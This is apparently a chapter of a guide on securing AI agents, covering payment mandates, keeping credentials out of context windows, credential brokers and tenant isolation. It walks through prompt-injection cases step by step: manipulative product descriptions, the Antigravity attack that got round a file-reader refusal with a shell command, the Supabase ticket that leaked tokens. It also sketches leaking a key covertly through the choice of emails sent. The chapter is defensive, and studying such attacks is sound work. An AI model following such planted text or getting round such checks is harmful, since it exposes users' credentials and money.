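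In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a buyer who will be absent approves "open" mandates in advance, which contain conditions and the agent's public key. The agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase meets the conditions. *Agent Payments Protocol AP2*, a guide to the protocol's first version from the payment processor Worldline, gives the example of a buyer who wants a new model of sneaker from a named shop on release day for under €250. If a merchant isn't sure what the buyer wants, it can require the buyer to come back and confirm.

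The conditions resemble the company's refund rules. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists a range for each payment, a budget for the total, approved payees, permitted cards and dates, and a limit on how often the agent may reuse the mandate. The budget works only if someone keeps a running total of all payments. If a mandate permits cards from two providers and each provider counts only its own payments, the agent can spend up to $2,000 on a $1,000 budget.

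The units of a spending limit also need care. AP2 defines the payment range in cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, apparently in dollars. Software that read a limit of 20,000 cents as dollars would allow spending of $20,000 instead of $200.

### Card networks and processors in late 2026

Mastercard has separate products for identifying the agent and recording what the buyer wanted. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*, Agent Pay uses a token in the payment and verifies that the buyer authorised the agent, and both the merchant and the card issuer know that an agent is involved. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, records the buyer's intention as part of the payment. As Louck, Dvir and Stulman point out in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), this record helps settle disputes afterwards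 but doesn't prevent a bad payment.

Visa is still testing purchases by agents with its partners. In November, it extended its Agentic Ready programme to merchants and the companies that process their payments, with more than 140 participants. They will assess how to recognise, authenticate and process these purchases, according to Visa's announcement, reprinted by Business News This Week as *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce*.

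The companies are also working on common standards. Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure sign-in. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments group. Mastercard and Visa are working with the payments firm Ant International so that their agent protocols work together, according to McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026).

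EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a service for registering and retrieving what a consumer authorised. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). A merchant therefore can't yet count on an agent's order including a signed mandate.

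### What a valid signature leaves open

*Security and Privacy Considerations* for Google's AP2 assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and that any agent could be an attacker. AP2 therefore relies on the conditions in the mandates to limit the worst loss, which works only if someone sets suitable conditions. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for buyers who are present sets none. The sample agent for absent buyers does include a payee list and a limit on the amount.

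Louck and colleagues tested whether a merchant's product descriptions could manipulate a shopping agent that ran on the small Gemini models that AP2's samples use by default.

| What the product description did | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Instructed the agent to fetch another user's payment details | 90% |
| Instructed the agent to build a cart that differed from what the user was shown | 56% |
| Made a claim about stock or product lineage that favoured a more expensive item | 73.3% |

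The third attack is the hardest to stop because the text contains no instruction and the cart matches the merchant's listing. It worked on all 17 Google models in the study and on Google's consumer assistant. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time against a model from another company, so better training may help, but a buyer can't easily tell which models are resistant.

An attentive buyer who is present could reject an altered cart on the trusted surface, but they would have less reason to reject a more expensive item if the agent told them the cheaper one had sold out. If the buyer is absent, a $100 limit would cap the loss on one purchase at $100, though the buyer could still get the wrong item.

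Louck and colleagues also built a defence that ties each lookup of payment details to the user's session and compares every line of the cart with the listing. In their tests, it blocked the first two attacks without blocking any legitimate purchases. It can't identify the third attack, so it asks the user to confirm any spending that the original request did not authorise. Users may tire of these confirmations and approve them without checking, but they can avoid them by stating a budget at the start.

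These experiments are much larger than those in *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi et al., 2026), the first published attack on AP2. According to Louck and colleagues, that study ran ten trials of a single task, buying basketball shoes.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2. They rated eight as high and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. No complete public deployment of the protocol existed, so they built their own.

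The count of eight depends heavily on the scoring formula. Aviv and colleagues used version 0.5 of OWASP's AIVSS, which averages the CVSS base score with a score for the agent's features. Hostile text that shapes a mandate before anyone signs it scores 7.2 (high) under that version, but 9.4 (critical) under version 0.8 with the same inputs. Reuse of a valid mandate by a single agent rises from 6.3 (medium) to 9.3. The catalogue of threats is therefore more useful than the ratings.

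Payee lists are weaker in one of the arrangements they studied, where a buyer may approve a marketplace as the payee without knowing which seller will supply the goods. If the shop-software company took payments under its own name, a list containing only that name would allow payments to all 400 merchants.

A manipulated agent may also be able to use one mandate for several purchases. Suppose a buyer authorises one pair of shoes for up to $200, and the agent signs for a pair at each of five shops. Each purchase meets the limit, but the total can reach $1,000. AP2 forbids the agent to sign overlapping purchases, but an attacker who controls the agent can make it break that rule. AP2 allows credential providers, networks and processors to reject the extra purchases but doesn't require them to, so the buyer could be charged more than $200.

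All these results come from tests, not from losses in customers' accounts. Mastercard's chief executive says the market is in its early days, so even if no losses had been recorded, that would be weak evidence that the schemes are safe.

### Who bears the loss

AP2 does not settle whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the card issuer or the payment processor is accountable when an agent makes a bad purchase. It provides signed records to help payment networks set those rules, but leaves the details of resolving disputes out of scope.

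The records could count against a buyer whom a merchant has deceived. If a false claim about stock leads an agent to buy a more expensive item within the buyer's limit, every signature is still valid and the purchase meets every condition. The mandates then prove that the buyer authorised such a purchase, but not that the merchant told the truth. To dispute the purchase, the buyer would need a copy of the product description as the agent read it.

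OpenAI says that the person or organisation that deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. This is guidance from a supplier that benefits from it, not a legal ruling, but it is a sensible planning assumption for the support assistant, because refunds go out through the company's own payment system with valid credentials. Before the assistant issues any refunds, the company and each merchant should agree in the merchant's contract which of them pays for a wrong refund. Both sides can see from the daily caps how much money is at stake.

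## Keeping secrets out of the context window

The support assistant's API key is still in its system prompt, where the refund caps and the approval gate don't protect it. Suppose it's the key to the company's account with its payment provider, and the developers put it there so the model could copy it into each refund call. Anyone with the key could then issue refunds from their own computer, without caps or a reviewer.

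### Secrets and sensitive data

A company can keep its own secrets, such as passwords and API keys, out of the context window altogether. A model never needs to read a key, because ordinary software can attach the key to a request after the model has made it. A shopper's home address is sensitive, but it isn't a secret in this sense because it doesn't unlock anything. The company can't cancel and replace a leaked address as it could a key, but the assistant may need to read the address to answer a question about a parcel. The company therefore has to limit how much sensitive data the model sees.

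Some secrets are easy to miss. The download links that Copilot Cowork leaked worked for anyone who had them, so each link was in effect the password to a file. Password-reset links and one-time login codes work the same way.

Knowing a secret is also different from being able to use the authority it grants. An employee can get an invoice paid by asking the finance department, without knowing the bank password. The department can refuse, and the employee loses this ability when they leave the company. Someone who knows the password can pay anyone at any time until the company changes it.

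### Telling the model to keep a secret

Designers should assume that anyone who can steer the model can read everything in its context window. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, prohibits giving the model any access to credentials, because it could use or expose them, or an attacker could manipulate it into disclosing them.

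Telling the model to keep the key confidential will probably stop most disclosures to curious users, and current models resist most attacks. But the instruction is only more text in the same sequence as the attacker's, and one failure is enough to expose the key. The attacker can then use it until someone revokes it, whereas tricking the model into issuing a refund yields only one refund per success.

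The company could also have software search every outgoing message for the key, but a manipulated model could evade the search by writing the key backwards or putting a word between the characters. It could even disclose the key without writing any text, by choosing which of the assistant's 16 standard emails to send, which no reviewer would see. Each email could stand for one hexadecimal digit, so 32 emails would disclose a 32-digit key. With a limit of five emails a day to each address, an attacker could collect them in one day with seven addresses or in a week with one.

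### System prompts, memory, tool results and logs

The company should write the system prompt as though its customers will read it. The prompt should contain no keys, and code has to enforce any rule that matters, such as a refund limit. Leaking the rest, such as instructions about tone, might be embarrassing, but telling the model to keep it confidential is enough protection. Hiding how a defence works also helps somewhat, but it can't replace a stronger control, since most attacks on the MELON defence succeeded even when the attacker didn't know its design.

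A secret in stored memory can enter many context windows, including later ones that contain an attacker's text. Paul's attack on Claude's web fetch tool drew on stored memories, and could presumably have extracted a password from them. The instruction files that coding agents load at the start of a session pose the same risk. Radware's *The New .env*, a security vendor's study of keys left in such files, found mostly keys for Google's Gemini models, along with keys for payment services and passwords for production databases. In two-thirds of the projects that leaked a key this way, the key appeared in no other documentation, which suggests that developers had written it down for the agent.

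Tool results can contain secrets that nobody meant to give the model. A lookup might return a customer's whole record, including a password-reset link, and customers sometimes type passwords into support tickets. Code should return only the fields the task needs. It can also remove text that looks like an API key. This works for Google's keys, which begin with `AIza`, but not for a password someone made up.

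Logs may keep a copy of the context window long after a session ends, and often more people can read the logs than can use the application. Coding tools also save secrets. When a developer chooses "allow always" for a command in Claude Code, the tool writes the exact command to a hidden file, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). If the command contained a password, the file will contain it too, and developers have published such files along with their software. A security professional who writes as ironPeak describes finding database passwords and API keys in such a file after committing it to a code repository.

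These leaks can happen without an attacker or a manipulated model. To limit them, Kasselman and colleagues recommend that services log an identifier or hash of each credential instead of the credential itself.

### A file restriction that did not cover the shell

A developer might keep a key out of the prompt and store it in a file that the agent may not open. In November 2025, PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* showed how such a restriction failed in Google's coding product. Many programmers store passwords in a file called `.env` and list it in another file, `.gitignore`, so that they don't share it with the rest of their code. By default, Antigravity's file reader refused to open anything on that list. The attack got around this as follows:

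1. The user asked the agent to follow an integration guide from the web. The guide contained instructions in one-point type to collect code and credentials and send them to a supposed visualisation tool.
2. The agent tried to open `.env`, and the file reader refused.
3. The agent ran `cat`, a standard command that prints a file, in the terminal. The terminal had no such restriction.
4. The agent put the credentials into a web address at the public request-logging service that Antigravity allowed by default, and a second agent opened the address in a browser.

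The restriction was deterministic and worked as designed, but it controlled one tool instead of the file. It therefore failed Anderson's requirement that no request can bypass the monitor. If the operating system had denied the agent's account access to the file, neither the file reader nor the terminal could have opened it.

Human approval didn't help, because the recommended settings let the agent decide when a command needed review. Google warned new users about data theft. PromptArmor published without the usual private notice to Google because the company had indicated that it already knew of the risk.

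Careful designs can have the same gap. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that CapScope's read permissions cover its file-reading tool, but permitted commands such as `grep` can read files outside those permissions. They say that anyone who needs confidentiality must also restrict file access with a sandbox.

Seven months later, in June 2026, *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) reported that Antigravity's agent could still reach credentials because it could read environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to programs and often include passwords. A hostile web page could make the agent send data out through an image.

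Willison recommends that any credentials a coding agent can read should belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits. The credentials could still leak, but a leak would do much less damage.

### A password file read in ten sessions

In another case, an assistant exposed passwords with no attacker involved. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, an engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed it to an access token in a configuration file that also held production passwords and credentials for an internal human resources system. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an outside AI service.

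When the assistant later worked on a fresh copy of the project without this file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It then reported that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

The source is NordLayer, a security vendor whose monitoring product recorded the sessions. TechRadar doesn't name the company or the assistant, so outsiders can't check the account. The mistake is ordinary enough to be believable, but one case doesn't show how common it is.

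Although the passwords went to an AI provider rather than a known thief, the company had good reason to replace them, because it couldn't be sure who would see the provider's copies or how long they would exist. The assistant also had the passwords in its context window while it read proposed changes. If an outsider had written one of those changes, it could have contained hidden instructions to disclose the passwords.

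The assistant needed only one token. Storing it separately would have kept the other credentials out of the ten sessions, although the environment variables would have needed their own protection.

### Measured rates of leaked credentials

The best-known figures on leaked secrets come from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding them. It counted nearly 29 million secrets exposed on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), a machine-written summary. Code changes made with AI tools leaked secrets at twice the rate of those made by human developers alone.

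The tools may not have caused this difference, because developers who use them may have less experience or may work more often on projects that need API keys. The figures also cover secrets saved in public code, not secrets that a model disclosed from its context window. Nobody appears to have published how often deployed assistants disclose secrets that way.

Leaked secrets often keep working for a long time. TurboGeek's *29 Million Secrets Leaked*, a blog post and a weak source, cites GitGuardian's figure that 64% of the secrets leaked in 2022 were still active in 2025. The likely reason, according to Security Ledger (2026), is that organisations hesitate to revoke a credential because an important system might stop working. Credentials that expire automatically avoid this problem, since the systems that use them already have to obtain new ones regularly.

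### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a service that holds secrets and adds them to approved requests, so that the model never sees them. With a broker, the support assistant would issue a refund like this:

1. The model outputs a call to `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount. The tool no longer takes a key as an argument.
2. The monitor checks the call, a reviewer accepts it, and the application stores the accepted request.
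3. The application proves its own identity to the broker and passes on the stored request.
4. The broker checks that a reviewer accepted exactly this request and that the refund caps allow it.
5. The broker obtains a token from the payment provider. The token expires after five minutes and can only refund this payment, up to this amount.
6. The broker attaches the token and sends the request to the provider's address, which is fixed in the broker's settings.
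7. The broker returns the outcome and a reference number to the application, which passes them to the model.

If the provider offers only long-lived keys instead of such narrow tokens, the broker has to attach one of those keys. The key still stays out of the context window, but a copy leaked from somewhere else, such as a server log, would be far more useful to a thief than an expired token.

The broker should send the key only to a fixed address, because a model that could choose the destination could have the key sent to an attacker's server. The broker should also return only named fields from the provider's response, since an error message might repeat the key. It should refuse any operation whose result is a secret, such as creating a new API key.

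If an agent can run commands, the broker must also be somewhere the agent can't access, such as on another machine. If the broker kept the key in a settings file on the same computer, and the agent's account could read that file, the agent could print the key with `cat`, as Antigravity's agent did.

### What a manipulated model can still request

A manipulated model can still request any operation that the broker permits. The broker can't distinguish a valid refund request prompted by an honest complaint from one prompted by a hostile ticket. If it accepted every request, the key would stay secret, but an attacker could still use the model to obtain refunds.

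The broker forces an attacker to work through the assistant, so the caps and the reviewer apply to every refund, and the attacker's access ends when the company switches the assistant off. An attacker with a copied key could continue after that.

This protection works only if the agent has no other credentials. TechRadar describes a second incident in which a company's approved connection appeared to block an assistant from reading internal documents. An employee asked the assistant whether an API token would provide another way in, and it did. A company that installs a broker also has to control who can create tokens and give them to an agent.

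A broker is also an attractive target because it holds many secrets in one place. If an outside platform runs the broker, OpenAI makes that platform responsible for protecting the credentials and the customer responsible for limiting what those credentials can access. An unrestricted key would leave the customer exposed even if the broker were well defended.

### Task-scoped tokens and revocation

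OpenAI recommends creating a token for each task, tied to the agent and to the person or system that started the task. Software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each limited to one resource and one action. For example, a credential for refunding one payment can't be used to read orders.

A short token lifetime isn't enough by itself, because a script can send hundreds of requests in five minutes. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds an access token in a log or a crash report and uses it to start a new transaction for a larger amount. They recommend exchanging the access token for a transaction token before passing the request between a service's internal components. The transaction token includes details such as the amount, and the components reject the token if anyone changes those details.

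Software can also bind a credential to a private key that never leaves the sender's machine. The credential then works only if the sender signs the request with that key, so a thief who copies the credential from a log can't use it. An ordinary API key is a bearer credential, which works for whoever holds it. Kasselman and colleagues consider static API keys unsuitable for identifying agents partly because they lack this binding.

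Tokens can also identify both the agent and the user it is acting for, so the receiving service can check both. This partly addresses the confused deputy problem, because the service can refuse an order lookup that the user has no right to make. It doesn't help when a hostile document prompts an action that the user is entitled to take.

Stopping an agent doesn't cancel its credentials. OpenAI warns that another service may hold a token that still works after the task ends, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. Someone responding to an attack therefore has to stop the agent and revoke its credentials. They also have to find tokens the broker issued earlier, because shutting off the broker only prevents new ones.

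How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how services check tokens. A service that checks each token with the issuer can reject a revoked one at once, but a service that checks only the signature and expiry date will accept a revoked token until it expires, unless the service receives notice of the revocation. Kasselman and colleagues recommend existing standards for sending such notices, and would require recipients to stop using revoked tokens they have stored.

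### Standards for agent identity

Most of these recommendations reuse existing technology. Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including AWS, Okta and OpenAI, propose no new protocol. They rely mainly on OAuth 2.0, a widely used framework that lets a program act for a user without receiving the user's password.

The IETF's working group on identities for software adopted Kasselman and colleagues' July 2026 draft and had replaced it with its own draft by September. The group is still working on the text, so it isn't an IETF standard. OpenAI's guide gives similar advice, but it cites the draft, and one of the draft's contributors works for OpenAI, so the agreement between the two documents is weak evidence that the wider industry has settled on this approach.

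The draft also leaves out of scope the difficult step of translating a request in ordinary language into a list of permissions, which has to happen before any token can be limited to the task. Progent uses a language model for this, but forged text in a conversation summary led models used this way to permit payments to an attacker. A token limited to those permissions would still allow the payments.

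Kasselman and colleagues set a stricter standard for human approval than many products do. They don't count a click in the agent's own interface as authorisation until the server that issues tokens has recorded it in a grant that others can verify. An agent that skipped or faked the approval screen would then have no token for the action. They note that mid-task confirmations may need further design work.

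The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Research on agent security and identity is one of the initiative's three areas, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST also took comments until 2 April on a project to apply existing identity standards to agents, which may lead to a demonstration. NIST's frameworks are not binding, but Pillsbury notes that they often influence regulators and procurement requirements. Neither effort appears to have produced a finished standard for agent credentials, but companies can already use a broker and short-lived tokens.

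### Moving the support assistant's key

The company removes the key from the system prompt and changes the refund tool so that the broker supplies the credential. It also revokes the old key, because copies may remain in logs and past conversations, and an attacker may already have one. The new key exists only in the broker. It permits only refunds, and the payment provider enforces its $5,000 daily cap.

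| Where the API key is | Worst path before an independent decision | People and money | Reversal and detection | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the system prompt | A ticket leads the model to disclose the key, and the attacker then uses it directly | Everything the key allows | The company can revoke the key but may be unable to undo earlier use | Critical |
| Behind the broker | A ticket leads the model to put bad refund requests in the approval queue | No money moves until a reviewer accepts; careless approvals could then cost up to $5,000 a day | The reviewer can refuse, and the broker records each use of the key | Low |

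The score covers only attacks through the model. Someone who broke into the broker could still steal the new key, although the provider's cap would limit the loss to $5,000 a day until the company revoked the key.

The company also moves the order database password into the broker. This keeps the password away from the model, but order data stays at critical because the service account can still read all 400 merchants' orders, and a manipulated model can request any of them.

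## Keeping other tenants' data out of reach

The company needs tenant isolation to protect the order data. Tenant isolation prevents software working for one customer of a shared service from reading or changing another customer's data. A breach of that isolation is a form of horizontal privilege escalation, in which a user gains access to another user's resources. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from vertical escalation, in which a user gains an administrator's powers.

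### Where to enforce the separation

The company could tell the model, in the system prompt, to look up only the orders of the merchant whose ticket it is handling. It could instead let the model look up anything and have code search each reply for other merchants' data. Or, before the database returns any orders, code could work out which ones the ticket justifies reading.

Telling the model to use only one merchant's data is no more reliable than telling it to keep a key secret. Ji and colleagues tested a smart-home agent protected by SecAlign, a method that trains a model to resist injected text. They combined the homeowner's request to read guests' messages with a guest's demand that the agent ignore its instructions and open the front door. The attack remained practical despite the training, and they conclude that such systems must keep different users' contexts separate.

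A filter on replies runs after the model has read the data. It will catch some accidents, such as the model confusing two shoppers called Smith, but a manipulated model can evade it, just as it could evade a filter that searches replies for the API key.

Checking authorisation before retrieval still works when an attacker controls the model, because the model can't disclose data it never received. But the code has to know who each request is for, and it can't rely on the model for that information.

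### The same query in two forms

Suppose the assistant is handling a ticket for merchant 217, and its lookup tool runs this query:

`SELECT status, address FROM orders WHERE merchant_id = ? AND order_number = ?`

In the unsafe form, the model supplies both values. A manipulated model can therefore pass 218 as the merchant number and receive that merchant's order, even though the query is parameterised.

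The safe form uses the same query text, but the tool accepts only an order number. Application code takes the merchant number from the session, which is the server's own record of who has logged in or which shop's form the ticket came through. If the model passes the number of an order that belongs to merchant 218, the query returns no rows. The tool should then return the same message as it does for an order that doesn't exist, since "not permitted" would confirm that the order is real.

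The safe form depends on developers adding the merchant condition to every query. If an application has 80 queries and one lacks the condition, that one leaks. A row-level rule moves the condition into the database. In PostgreSQL it could look like this:

`CREATE POLICY one_merchant ON orders USING (merchant_id = current_setting('app.merchant_id')::int)`

A developer also has to switch on row-level security for the table. The application then sets `app.merchant_id` to 217 at the start of the request, and the database applies the condition to every row. Even `SELECT * FROM orders` returns only merchant 217's orders. If the application never sets the value, the query fails instead of returning every merchant's orders.

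This protection can fail in several ways. PostgreSQL by default exempts the table's owner, administrators and any account with permission to bypass the rule, so the assistant should use none of these accounts. Because applications tend to reuse one database connection for many requests, the merchant number should expire with each transaction. Otherwise, the next request may use it too. A model that can write its own SQL could also change `app.merchant_id`, so it needs a separate database account for each merchant, with limits it can't alter.

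Views can also bypass a correct row-level rule. A view is a stored query that other queries treat as a table. AAIF's *A deep dive into the keynote by Pedro Rodrigues* describes a demonstration at a 2026 conference in which a coding agent created a view for a dashboard. Views in Supabase, the database service, bypass row-level rules by default. The agent didn't account for this, and it exposed private data to `anon`, the role for visitors who haven't logged in. Rodrigues's remedy was an instruction file that makes the agent check current documentation. That probably prevents many such mistakes, but a test is more reliable because it works whoever wrote the view. The test logs in as one merchant, requests another's orders and fails if any come back.

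### Whose rights the agent uses

An agent can use a service account with access to every tenant's data, a service account restricted to the session's tenant, or the rights of the person it is working for. If it uses the person's rights, the existing access control enforces most of the necessary limits. For example, an employee who can't open an order in the shop software can't open it through the agent either.

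An agent can act with an employee's rights without logging in as that employee. OpenAI advises companies to keep an agent's identity separate from employees' identities and to enforce authorisation at the resource itself. If each request identifies both the agent and the employee, the order database can allow only the actions that both are permitted to take.

Limiting the model to the employee's permissions gives much less protection when an outsider's text is steering it. Willison (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, relays a proof of concept against a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server from Atlassian, a work-tracking software company. An outsider submits a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When an employee uses an AI feature on the ticket, the model follows those instructions with the employee's permissions and can put internal data into the ticket, where the outsider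 can read it.

### A support ticket and a privileged role

Row-level rules were also in place in the 2025 Supabase demonstration, but they didn't stop a coding assistant from copying private access tokens into a support ticket. General Analysis, which devised the attack, connected a Supabase database to the coding tool Cursor through Supabase's MCP server. The assistant worked as `service_role`, which bypasses all row-level rules, according to General Analysis's account, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

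1. An attacker submits a support ticket addressed to the coding assistant. The ticket asks it to read a table called `integration_tokens` and add the contents to the ticket as a new message, according to Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*.
2. A developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets, and the hostile text enters the context window.
3. The assistant queries the token table. The database checks the role, finds that no row-level rule applies to it and returns the tokens.
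4. The assistant writes the tokens into the ticket, where the attacker reads them.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) answers that MCP does not bypass row-level rules, although the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. This is technically correct, because the rules exempted the server's role as designed. But with that exemption, nothing prevented the ticket from exposing the tokens. If the assistant had queried the database with the ticket author's rights, and the rules denied customers access to that table, step 3 would have returned no rows.

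Supabase had wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands embedded in them, and had experimented with classifiers. It found that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. It also says no customer has reported a leak through MCP, so the case remains a demonstration.

Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data, and to use a development database or anonymised copies instead. That suits a developer building a prototype, but a support assistant has to read real orders. Its owner would benefit more from an MCP server that Supabase plans to build, which would reuse an application's existing permissions and row-level rules. Supabase's option to limit an agent to one project does not isolate tenants, because a single project may hold the data of all an application's customers.

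### A fault at Asana with no attacker

A bug can expose one customer's data to another without any hostile text. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* explains that Asana, which sells project-management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 that lets products such as ChatGPT and Copilot work with a company's Asana data. UpGuard (2025), quoting Asana's notice to customers, reports that a bug could have shown one organisation's information to MCP users in another. The bug was apparently there from the first day. Asana found it 34 days later, on 4 June, then took the server down and fixed the code.

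Asana said the fault did not result from a hack, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed the exposed information. Asana notified every customer with a user who had tried the server, since any of them might be affected. SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) attributes the exposure to a logic flaw. Asana planned to provide its full analysis only on request, so outsiders can't easily tell which check was missing or wrong.

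Asana fixed the bug quickly compared with the rest of its response. It wrote to customers on 16 June, 12 days after finding the bug. In the meantime its status notice described the outage as maintenance, according to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). The letter asked customers to check the data they had retrieved and delete anything belonging to another organisation. Asana could fix its code alone, but removing the leaked data depended on these customers, some of whom may also have had copies in their chat histories with an AI provider. The scoring procedure therefore assumes the company cannot retrieve leaked data.

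Asana's developer page *MCP Server* had warned that the server was an experimental beta and that users might encounter bugs. Customers who accepted the warning probably expected bugs to cause wrong answers rather than to show them other companies' projects.

Testing the server with hostile prompts might well have missed the fault, because nobody had to manipulate a model to trigger it. A test with two invented organisations, in which a user of one repeatedly asks for data while the other is active, would have been more likely to find it. Companies should repeat such tests for every new interface to existing data, because a check in a website's code doesn't protect records that a new server reads by a different path.

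### Documents in a shared search index

Many assistants answer from documents instead of database rows. The application cuts each document into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the application finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and puts them in the context window. An embedding doesn't record who could open the original document, so if the index holds documents from many customers, the application has to store the tenant and the permitted readers with each passage.

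The application should also apply these restrictions before it ranks the passages. Suppose 400 merchants have similar documents in one index, and the application picks the 20 closest passages before discarding those of other merchants. Each passage has a one in 400 chance of belonging to the right merchant, so about 95% of searches would end with no passages. This is safe as long as code discards the other merchants' passages before they reach the model, but it makes the assistant useless, and a developer under pressure may loosen the filter to get results. If the application searches only the merchant's own passages, it gets the 20 closest of those.

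A separate index for each tenant is even stricter. Customers' documents can't get mixed if a developer forgets a filter, and the company can delete a departing customer's data in one step. However, the company then has to run 400 indexes.

Copied access rights go out of date. Suppose an index copies permissions from a company's file store every midnight, and a manager removes an employee's access to the payroll folder at 9 a.m. The assistant will keep answering the employee's questions from that folder for another 15 hours. The file store could send each change to the index as it happens, or the application could check current permissions in the file store for the few passages it is about to use, though this check delays every answer. Recording which groups may read a document, instead of listing their members, also helps if the application looks up membership at each search. Someone who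 leaves a group then loses the access it gave them immediately.

Deleting a document should also remove its passages and anything derived from them, including summaries, which are easy to forget. Only people who may read all the source documents should be able to read a summary of them, as with the labels that Costa and colleagues attach to combined data. If a manager's assistant saves a summary that draws on the payroll folder, and the index treats it as an ordinary note, everyone can search the salaries.

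### Memory, caches and logs

An assistant with long-term memory can carry data between tenants even if every lookup is confined to one. For example, the model might learn from one merchant's ticket that a discount code calms customers whose parcels are late, save this as a general lesson, and then offer the code to another merchant's shoppers. A false lesson planted by an attacker would spread the same way. OpenAI tells companies to check that persistent context is isolated, so that harmful influence can't persist across users. Application code should use the session to choose the memory store, just as it does to choose the merchant number for a query. If a lesson is useful to all merchants, a person can check it for customers' data and add it to the shared instructions.

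Answer caches save money by storing replies to common questions. If an application looks up stored replies by the wording of the question alone, the second shopper who asks "Where is my order?" may receive the first shopper's address. The application should also look up replies by merchant and person, or store only replies that contain no private data.

Model providers may also keep a prompt cache. When two prompts begin with the same text, the provider can reuse the computation for that text, so the model starts answering the second prompt sooner. If customers share the cache, an attacker can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send the guess and time the answer. A fast answer suggests somebody recently sent the same text. The guess itself enters the cache, so the attacker gets only one clean measurement until the entry expires. Response times also vary for other reasons. Guessing works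 best when there are few possibilities, such as which of 50 products appears in a standard form.

The company sends all its prompts from one account, so the 400 merchants would share a cache even if the provider kept a separate one for each account. The company could place a long random value, different for each merchant, between its standard instructions and the merchant's data. All merchants would still share the cached instructions, but a person writing through one merchant's form could not reproduce the opening of another merchant's prompt. Timing is less of a concern for the support assistant, which answers by email, than for a live chat.

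Logs combine data from tenants that the application keeps separate. An engineer who connects a debugging agent to the full logs gives it every merchant's data, along with text that strangers wrote. OpenAI suggests keeping references and records of decisions for later review, while storing as little of the content as possible. If each entry also includes a merchant number, code can limit the debugging agent to entries for the merchant whose problem it is investigating.

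### An employee who serves several tenants

Some people are entitled to see more than one tenant's data. Suppose Priya, who works for the shop-software company, handles tickets for 60 merchants. If an assistant has all her access rights, a hostile ticket from one merchant's shopper can manipulate it into reading the data of all 60.

The assistant should therefore have her rights only for the ticket's merchant. When she opens a ticket for a different merchant, the application should start a new context window, because the old one contains the first merchant's data and may contain hostile text. She may find this inconvenient, but she can still open any of the 60 merchants' records in the ordinary software.

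Priya will sometimes need to compare merchants, for example to see whether a payment fault affects several of them. Code can count the failed payments for each merchant and give the model the totals, in a session that contains no text from tickets. If she needs the model to read the records themselves, the application should show the result only to her and give that session no other way to send data.

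### One conversation with several sets of rights

Shared conversations are harder to protect because people with different permissions steer the same model. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proposes that an action should go ahead only if everyone who influenced it has permission to take it. This is close to David C's privilege-drop rule, extended to a context window that several people write to.

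Conflux records which principals, meaning users or other agents, contributed information to an action. It allows the action only if every one of those principals currently has permission to take it. If the set of principals is unknown or empty, Conflux blocks the action. The permissions come from the organisation's existing access control, so nobody has to write a separate policy for the agent.

In one example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status given in a report that Ben wrote. Ben has influenced the update by supplying the status, so Conflux allows it only if both he and Ava have permission to change the record. If Ben doesn't, the agent has to refuse, even though Ava could read the report and type in the same status herself.

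Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that no deterministic check can enforce this rule from the text and the user's request alone. Much as in Fei and colleagues' proof about summaries, the problem is that an attacker can write exactly the same words as an authorised colleague. The system therefore has to record separately who wrote each document.

Their guarantee rests on five assumptions:

- Every action passes through the check, as a reference monitor requires.
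- No step loses the record of who contributed.
- The set of contributors is known and not empty.
- The permissions are current.
- The action that runs is the one that the check approved.

The record of contributors is probably the hardest to keep, because when Ava pastes a stranger's message into the conversation, the system will presumably record her as the author.

This rule could well block a lot of ordinary work, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt don't claim that an agent under it stays useful. Their AgentDojo runs cover only reading, so they provide no evidence about actions that change something. Changing the order of the work can recover some of the lost usefulness. If Ava's task doesn't depend on Ben's report, the agent can finish the task before reading the report.

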